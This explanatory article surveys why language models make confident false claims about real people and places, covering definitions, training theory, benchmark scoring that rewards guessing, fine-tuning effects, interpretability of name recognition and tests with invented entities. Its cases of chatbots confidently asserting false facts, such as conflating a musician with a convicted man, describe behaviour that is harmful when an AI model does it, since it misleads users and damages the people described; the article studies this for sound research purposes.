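# False claims by language models about real people and places, and the risk they pose in hiring and finance

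## What counts as a false claim about a real person or place?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes make false claims about real people and places. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, meaning plausible but false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a small test in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI and the paper's first author.

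Researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2002). The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). All three titles and years were wrong; the correct year is 2001. None of the models searched the web. The researchers also asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

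The wrong answers in this test look plausible. Each title would suit a thesis in Kalai's field, and each university is a likely place for him to have written it. But the test covered only one man's dissertation, so it cannot show how often such errors happen, and the researchers ran it in May 2025 on models that newer ones have since replaced. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions, including an investment fund that supposedly trades on the New York Stock Exchange.

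### How a model comes to answer questions

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a language model processes an enormous amount of text in short chunks (tokens) and learns to predict which token comes next. *Notice On Model Training* (2024), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, likens the result to a sophisticated autocomplete. It adds that a model does not store text like a database and cannot access its training data once training is over. So when someone asks about Kalai's dissertation, the model generates words that are likely to follow the question instead of looking up a record.

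OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the first Kalai paper, explains that training text isn't labeled true or false. It contains only examples of fluent writing, from which the model learns patterns. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't infer a stranger's birthday this way because it follows none.

The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model generates several responses to the same prompt, human reviewers rate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses like the highly rated ones. Developers also train it on examples of good answers. Post-training reduces false statements but does not eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is partly because most tests of models give credit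 for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

The chatbots in the dissertation test answered closed-book, meaning from what they had learned in training, without search or documents. A grounded answer draws on documents or search results supplied with the question. An Axios reporter noted in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* in May 2026 that grounding makes answers more accurate but not error-free. In either setting, a model can also abstain by saying that it does not know or by declining to answer. Abstaining would have been the right response to the birthday question, and the prompt included an instruction to do so.

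Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* (2024) uses weather forecasting as an example. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% of such days. Similarly, about 70% of the statements to which a calibrated model assigns a 70% probability should be true. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy, since a calibrated model can still be wrong often. It also concerns probabilities inside the model, which readers of a chatbot's answer normally never see, so a date of birth can be worded the same way whether the model gives it a 30% or a 99% probability. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of both Kalai papers, said in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, and that post-training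 reduces both hallucination and calibration.

### False by what standard?

Researchers agree that a hallucination fails to match something. They disagree about what that something is.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. When chatbots began answering questions without a source document, the meaning shifted towards statements that are false about the world. In the paper's example of how these standards conflict, a user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is correct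 by the standard of general question answering but a hallucination by the standard used for summaries, because it contradicts the passage.

A third standard is the training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, reserves "factuality" for agreement with the world and "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, so a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is not hallucinating. One of the paper's examples is a question about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. A model that describes the shop's unique collections is hallucinating, since nothing in its training data could support the description.

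Drawing the line at what the training data contained helps developers choose the right remedy for an error. Abstention can stop a model from fabricating, but supplying documents also adds knowledge. However, outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes this point about closed-book question sets such as SimpleQA, a widely used test of short factual questions: counting wrong answers as hallucinations in this sense would require evidence that the training data held the right answers, and usually nobody has it. The standard also works badly for a person with a damaging rumour about them on the web. If a model repeats the rumour to an employer, it makes no difference to that person whether the model invented it or learned it from its training data.

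The technical terms reflect the same disagreement. Most authors agree that an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the text in the prompt, but definitions of "extrinsic" vary more. In older work on summaries, it meant a statement that the source could neither confirm nor refute. Bang and colleagues use it for conflict with the training data, and Kalai and colleagues use it for conflict with the training data or with external reality.

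Liu and colleagues propose a way to combine all of these. Whoever evaluates a model should specify a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown. An answer *y* to an input *x* contains a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *y*, where *T* is the function that assigns the truth value. A biography with nineteen correct statements and one invented conviction therefore rightly counts as containing a hallucination. For claims about real people and places, the natural reference is the real world, plus the cited document where an answer cites one.

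Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only confident errors should be called hallucinations, because "I am not sure, but" gives the reader a reason to check. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. Published hallucination rates therefore often combine confident errors with hedged ones, though the two would affect a recruiter or a bank clerk quite differently.

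### Lies, bias and old news

A language model can give a wrong answer about a dissertation without lying, which would require it to believe one thing and say another in order to mislead. Some researchers therefore prefer the word "confabulation". Kim and colleagues trace the word to clinical use, where it describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false accounts without intending to deceive. They add that language models work by fundamentally different mechanisms.

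Some wrong answers become correct when the user rephrases the question. Kim and colleagues call these semantic illusions, after the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Such an error is a slip rather than a deception, even though the correct information was available.

Bias is a consistent tilt in how a model treats a group of people, and it can do harm without any false statement. For example, a model may rank equally good applicants lower when their names suggest a particular origin, without stating anything untrue about them. Outdated information differs from hallucination in its cause, because the statement was true until the world changed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*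 (2026) lists errors, biases and outdated information separately among the things a model picks up from its training text. Outdated information is the hardest of these to distinguish from hallucination in practice, because the person it concerns experiences it as a falsehood.

### Five kinds of false claim

It helps to sort false claims about people and places by what a checker would have to do to expose them.

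Some false claims describe a person or place that doesn't exist. In July 2025, the website of an Australian tour company published an AI-generated article that recommended Weldborough Hot Springs in Tasmania. Saueurs (2026) reported in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* that Weldborough is a real village but has never had hot springs. In a June 2026 post on the blog Techdirt, Josh Richman listed five people whom a single news site had quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. None of the five exists. A search for the name will often show whether the person or place exists.

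Checking that a person or place exists will not catch a false claim about a real one, and may even make the error more credible. Saueurs describes two travellers who used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike up a mountain in Japan. The mountain and the ropeway down were real, but ChatGPT gave the wrong operating hours, and the travellers were stuck at the top in the dark. The Kalai answers are also errors of this kind, because they attributed the wrong thesis to a real man.

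Conflation joins facts about two or more entities into one description. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI-generated search summary that, according to the lawsuit, falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac has said the material came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. No court had tested the claims when CKOM, a Canadian radio station, carried the report in May 2026. Conflation is hard to check because every part of the description may be true of somebody. A checker who looks up the conviction will find it, so they also need to establish whose it was.

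Some false claims were once true. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer became wrong after the 2024 Paris games, though it matched everything in the training data. Job titles, addresses, company directorships and opening hours also go out of date, and old web pages continue to list the earlier details.

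Finally, a claim may lack support in the source that an answer cites. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which a news article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast and that its chief executive blamed supply problems. In the model's summary, the company beat the forecast and the chief executive praised its strong performance. The summary gives the correct revenue figure, which makes the rest easier to believe. A reader would have to open the article to find out that the chief executive never offered the praise.

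### Why people and places are a special case

Models are reliable about famous things. Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text. Most people and places appear far less often. A mid-career accountant or a village pub may appear on only a handful of web pages, or on one, and the statistics of pretraining make errors about such rarely mentioned facts hard to avoid.

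The facts that others want about a person or place also tend to be exact, such as a date, a degree, an employer, a street or a criminal record, so there is little room to be roughly right. A birthday has one correct date and, leap years aside, 364 incorrect ones, all equally plausible to a stranger. This exactness makes the claims checkable, at least in principle. Kalai could see at once that the three titles were wrong, but a reader who did not already know the answer would have had to suspect an error and check a library catalogue.

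That reader is often not the person harmed. MacIsaac learned of the summary only when a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with it and cancelled one of his concerts. The First Nation later apologised publicly. In Weldborough, 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour to find the springs, and the owner of a nearby pub had to tell them the springs did not exist. They had relied on a travel website's article, which was produced with a marketing contractor's AI tool.

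People in MacIsaac's position have limited means of removing the error from the model itself. Anthropic's 2024 notice, which covered people who had never used its products, let them request a correction when Claude produced inaccurate personal data about them. The company promised a reasonable effort but warned that the technical complexity of language models might sometimes make the correction impossible.

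## Why does training produce confident errors about little-known people?

Predicting text and stating facts are different tasks, and pretraining rewards only prediction. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates the difference with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the restaurant had good reviews. Sentences like this are common on the web, so a good predictor should treat them as likely, and it is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But when a model generates such sentences itself, they will nearly always be false, because no rule determines what a particular person had for lunch.

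Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that predicts text well must generate falsehoods of this kind at a certain rate, even if every sentence in its training data is true. In 2025 they and two colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". The proof covers only base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, so it does not explain why the errors survive post-training.

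### The Is-It-Valid problem

The 2025 proof by Kalai and colleagues starts from a task easier than writing, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. A classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, labels one statement at a time as valid or erroneous. Half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. For birthdays, the classifier would label a mix of names with correct dates and names with wrong ones.

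Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| the number of statements in each. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and erroneous otherwise. If *m* is the share of statements that this rule mislabels, and *err* is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes, then

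*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The rule can mislabel a statement in two ways, and the factor of two comes from both. In the first, the model gives an erroneous statement a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|. The erroneous statements share half of the test equally, so each makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of it. The mislabelled statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the labelling errors.

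The rule can also mislabel a true statement because its probability is too low. Suppose that such statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. If a model matches the training text in this respect, about 30% of its own output will also fall below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because each true statement below the threshold has a tiny probability and there are far more possible errors. The rest must be errors, so a labelling error rate of 15% again goes with a writing error rate of nearly 30%.

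In the formula, 2*m* measures how hard it is to tell true statements from false ones. If the classifier can do no better than a coin flip, *m* is one half and the model errs almost every time. The term |*V*|/|*E*| adjusts for questions with few possible wrong answers. It is tiny for a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), but so large for a yes-or-no question that the bound becomes useless. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

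A base model could avoid the bound only by having a large *δ*, but pretraining tends to reduce *δ*. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability as a group, scaling all of their probabilities down or up would improve its score. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements, GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards, though Kalai and Vempala note that these measurements came from a multiple-choice exam and not from free writing.

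A small *δ* is a much weaker property than the weather forecaster's kind of calibration. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a *δ* of zero, even though it couldn't tell true statements from false ones. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates several meanings of miscalibration. "Probabilistic" miscalibration means that a model's output fails to match a specified distribution, and "semantic" miscalibration means that its confidence fails to reflect whether it is right. The theorem's *δ* is closer to the probabilistic kind, but a recruiter who reads a model's answer about an applicant needs semantic miscalibration to be low.

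### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a classifier can only guess whether a stated birthday is correct if the training text never mentioned the person. The error rate therefore depends on how often such people come up. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this frequency, which can't be counted directly because the text leaves these people out.

Suppose a small collection of text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two local residents once each. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the birthday no longer appears in the collection, because only the residents' birthdays are mentioned just once. So the next birthday mentioned in text of the same kind has roughly a 20% chance of being one that the collection lacks. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. Turing's estimate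 of it is the share of mentions that are of birthdays mentioned exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate.

The same reasoning applies at the scale of a real model. Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday mentions, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Even if the model memorises every birthday in the text, about 20% of new mentions from the same sources will concern people whose birthdays it has never seen. A calibrated model states birthdays for such people as often as the sources do, but it has to guess among 365 dates, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It therefore gets about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all its birthday statements wrong. This is the basis for the rule that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

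The theorem itself includes some corrections. With *sr* for the singleton rate and *N* for the number of training examples, it states that with a probability of at least 99%,

*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

For 100 million mentions, the corrections other than *δ* subtract two percentage points, leaving a guaranteed minimum error rate of 18%. For one million mentions, they subtract about twelve points, and the minimum falls to 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the bound by much.

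The 20% error rate is an average over mentions, and famous people receive most of the mentions. In this example, the model is always right about Einstein and almost always wrong about a person who is missing from its training text. An employer who asks only about obscure applicants would see a far higher rate. An ideal learner memorises the facts about people whom the text mentions once, so its errors fall on people whom the text leaves out. The number of people mentioned once only indicates how many others are missing. A real model may well fail to memorise a fact from a single mention, which would add errors that the theorem does not cover.

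Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not by itself solve the problem, because the bound that Kalai and colleagues prove still holds when the text includes them. A calibrated model reproduces "I don't know" about as often as its training text contains it, and where the text usually gives a date, the model gives one too.

Some errors about people need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of books and articles tend to appear in several places, such as CVs, catalogues and other people's references. Few titles are therefore singletons, so the theorem gives no reason for models to invent them, yet invented references have been a notorious problem. The errors about Kalai's own dissertation may be another example, since theses also tend to appear in catalogues and on CVs. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is at fault, because a neural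 network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Models also repeat falsehoods in their training text, which the proof leaves out by assuming error-free data. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect real base models to do worse than the bound.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about people who are missing from its training text, but most tests score that reply no better than a wrong answer. If a correct answer scores one point and any other reply scores zero, guessing raises a model's average score even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365. With a 10% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions, a model that guesses would score about 100 points and make about 900 false statements, while a model that always says "I don't know" would make no false statements but score zero.

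The 2025 paper examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 illustrate this on SimpleQA. In the company's companion article, Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 99% of the questions, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini first, even though only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right, compared with nearly half for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

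The 2026 *Nature* paper tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a simple safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and abstain if they judged that their two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. But the safeguard also discarded some lucky guesses and some answers that were right for good reasons, so correct answers fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern with smaller losses of accuracy. A developer judged on accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard in all four cases, although it would have improved the models' scores under a rule that penalises wrong answers.

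This is good evidence about what benchmarks reward, but weaker evidence about why any particular model guesses, because the experiment did not train models under different grading schemes and compare the results. Guessing can indisputably raise a benchmark score, but how much of today's guessing comes from developers trying to raise those scores is still unknown.

### Testing the theory

Nobody outside the large developers can count how often a birthday appears in a commercial model's training text, so Miao and Kearns (2025) built small models on data they controlled. Their paper, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, takes the word "monofact" from Kalai and Vempala, who used it for a fact that appears once. Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director,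 a genre and a year. They could set the singleton rate by changing how often records repeated.

As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This confirms the direction of the effect, but the slope is only half what the simple rule suggests. The bound subtracts miscalibration, which increased with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns also found that the exact numbers varied with the type of model and data, so they treated the theorem as a guide to which factors affect hallucination. Similarly, the 20% in the birthday example assumes a perfectly calibrated model, and a real model's rate could be lower or higher.

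To get closer to the case of real people, they then invented 10,000 biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, and trained four small language models on them. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately miscalibrated one model by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training, which cut its hallucinations by roughly 40%. This is consistent with the theory, in which a larger miscalibration term lowers the bound. But that model was T5-small, whose design differs from that of most chatbots. In two versions of GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. The paper lists its reviewers by initials and institution, and they were evidently Kalai and Vempala themselves, so its support for their theorem is not entirely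 independent.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) found many errors that missing knowledge cannot explain. The study paired scientists with very similar careers and wrote a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The model had to choose between the two names without search. Over 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode.

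The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of questions, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. So in many cases the model could state a fact when asked directly but failed to use it when comparing two people. Across all the models and settings, at most 5.5% of errors occurred when the model got both separate questions wrong. Claude still did better when it knew both facts, with an error rate of 19%, compared with 40% when it did not.

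All eight combinations of model and setting made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so the models were not simply picking the more famous name. Hu, Tong and colleagues think the cause is a strong association between a particular person and a particular award, institution or field, which can outweigh the fact that should decide the question, but they could not inspect the training data to check this. Their test forced a choice between two names, so it does not measure how often models invent facts or fail to abstain. Gemini helped to write the questions, so it may not be fair to compare its low error rate with those of the other models.

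An error about a job applicant therefore does not prove that the model lacked the right information. The model could answer correctly if the employer asked directly about the same fact, even after getting it wrong in a profile.

### What happens when developers teach a model new facts

Developers can try to fill gaps in a model's knowledge by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues at the Technion and Google found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that this can backfire. They sorted thousands of questions about people, places and works by whether Google's PaLM 2 could already answer them, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer over many attempts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts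 and tested them on held-back questions.

The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and their accuracy on the test questions fell in proportion to how many unknown facts they learned. Accuracy fell most in a model that the researchers fine-tuned only on unknown facts for 50 passes through the data. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered, this model was 56% accurate. A copy whose training they stopped early, before it had learned most of the new facts, was 96% accurate, and a model fine-tuned for 50 passes on well-known facts was 98% accurate. Learning new facts had therefore made the model worse at using what it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models gain most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them how to use it.

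PaLM 2 is long out of date, but later work has found the same effect. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on facts it already knew, which were held out of training, peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts and changed nothing else, accuracy held steady, which suggests the new facts caused the drop. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism from another study that year, in which learning a new fact makes a model more likely to give the same answer in unrelated contexts.

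A company that fine-tunes a model on its own staff or client records would be doing something close to this experiment. The fine-tuning could introduce errors about people the model had previously described correctly, and a test that covered only the new records would miss those errors. Gekhman and colleagues avoided most of the harm by stopping training early or removing the facts the model didn't already know, but with either step the model learns few of the new records.

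### What the theorem does not prove

Kalai and colleagues note that their theorem does not show that hallucination is inevitable in the systems people actually use, although headlines often say it is. Their counterexample is a program with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because its output would look nothing like ordinary text. The theorem therefore describes a conflict between imitating text and avoiding falsehoods, and a developer can give up some of the imitation.

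Giving up calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a simpler property than calibration makes hallucination unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's original setting. They call this property innovation, meaning the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. With high probability, a model that innovates will also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone cannot remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. A model can still avoid hallucinating by repeating only what it has seen, or by abstaining in words that its training data already contain.

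This result relies on the strong assumption, which Kalai and Vempala also made, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. That is reasonable for a stranger's birthday, but much less so for other facts about people. Someone who works as a surgeon in Lyon very probably has a medical degree and probably speaks French, and a model can infer both without having read either. The setting also treats only what is in the source as true, so if a model is trained on Wikipedia, any statement that Wikipedia does not contain counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

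Search changes the problem further because the model no longer has to remember the fact. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, since a system could compare the answer with the document and filter out mistakes. The experiment with paired scientists supports this. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. But those profiles were accurate and belonged to the right people, whereas a search for a little-known applicant may find nothing or someone else with the same name.

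Grading answers only as right or wrong favours a guess even when a search finds nothing. Some searches for facts about people will always find nothing, because the answer is not public. The model then only needs to recognise that it lacks the answer, which can be much easier than finding it. OpenAI's companion article gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori. It can simply say that it doesn't know when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out how far to trust its answer.

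## What goes wrong when a model meets an unfamiliar or shared name?

A model can decline to answer a question about an unfamiliar person only if its computation distinguishes unfamiliar names from familiar ones. Researchers have found signals of name familiarity inside several models, but familiarity is a poor guide to whether a model has the particular fact a user wants. A familiar name may also belong to several people.

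### How a model recognises a name

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and updates the list over many layers of computation. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as basketball or an apology. To find them, they train a second network to re-express the model's activity as a few active features from a very large set.

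In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they used such features to build a stand-in for part of the model and traced which ones strengthened or weakened others as it processed a single prompt. They checked the resulting diagrams by changing features inside the model itself and seeing how its answer changed.

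Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered basketball. When they asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, it declined to answer. They found that refusal was the model's default. Features that respond to any exchange between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards saying that it lacks the information. Batkin's name activates features for unfamiliar names, which add to this push. Jordan's name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Other features, which link Jordan to basketball, then determine the reply.

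The researchers intervened on these features to test whether they cause the behaviour or merely accompany it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, reports that when the researchers artificially activated the "known" features during the question about Batkin, the model stopped declining and said, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" features had the same effect. Neither intervention gave the model any information about Batkin, so they changed only its readiness to answer.

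The mechanism can also fail without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, the model declined to name one. The researchers' explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model could not retrieve what he had written, so it produced a plausible title by association.

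If this is right, a moderately familiar name can be riskier than an unknown one. A model may decline to describe an applicant whose name it has never seen, but invent a publication for one whose name it has seen on a few papers. The wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation would fit this pattern, but that test recorded only the chatbots' answers, not what happened inside them.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for attributes of sports players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, and the same features worked across all four types. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made a model refuse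 to answer questions about known entities, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent attributes for unknown ones.

Ferrando and colleagues extracted the features from base models, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat versions. This suggests that a model learns to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and that post-training then links this distinction to refusing. The "unknown" features also disrupted a later step that normally carries an entity's attributes to the point where the model generates the answer.

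Fabricated answers depend little on the name in the question. In *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024) added random noise to a Llama 2 model's numerical representation of the key name in each prompt, then measured how far the model's word probabilities shifted. The average shift was 0.92 for correct answers and 0.21 for fabricated ones, though the comparison covered only twelve answers of each type.

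All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and much more capable ones have replaced them. Researchers cannot transfer a feature from one model to another, so they would have to look for it again in each new release. Claude and Gemma gave similar results, so newer models probably also have some form of name recognition. But how strongly it controls refusals depends on post-training, which differs between companies and releases. Anthropic's account of names is also based on only a handful of prompts, and its researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tests of behaviour are easier to repeat on newer models because they need no access to a model's internals.

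### Asking about things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models with questions about things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen generated 62,411 plausible names, 36,901 for technical terms and 25,510 for entities such as festivals, elections, accidents and battles, and tested 23 models on some or all of them.

Jung and Gonen made the terms by replacing words in real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", whose first word blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". They made entity names by joining a phrase that recurs in real names to a rarer word from the same category, such as the "Battle for Wagner" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then searched Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, for each candidate in four styles of capitalisation and discarded any that had an exact match.

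Unlike most tests of factual accuracy, this one doesn't need a list of correct answers. No date for the Battle for Wagner can be right, so a model that supplies one has hallucinated. The grader only has to classify whether a response abstains, and the hallucination rate is the share of responses that do not. Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. On a sample of 120 responses, it agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

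Something can exist without appearing in a collection of documents. A web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as real, though removing these did not change the findings. The grading rule also works poorly when a model answers about a real thing with a similar name without saying so. The answer may be true, but the user will probably not notice the switch. If this happened with a person's name, the user would receive an accurate description of somebody else.

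Six small open-weight models answered questions about the whole set. They hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether something existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what a name meant, which presumes that the thing exists. Jung and Gonen ran other models on smaller subsets. The table shows the percentage of responses that did not abstain when the entity was invented.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it refer to? | When was it? | Where was it? |
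|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

The wording of the question mattered a lot for most models. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rarely answered that an invented entity existed, but it gave a location for four out of five. These figures suggest that when a user is unsure about a name, it is better to ask whether the model has information about it before asking for details. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception and hallucinated less on dates and places than on existence. Part of its good record may come from a general tendency to abstain, because it also abstained relatively often on common things that do exist.

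Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four questions about entities. When models were asked where an invented entity was located, the hallucination rate rose from 3.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 36.2% for a 70-billion-parameter version, and from 16.1% for a smaller Qwen 3 model to 43.1% for a larger one. Specialised models gave mixed results. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated half as often as the general version on medical terms, but a model trained for legal work hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it came from.

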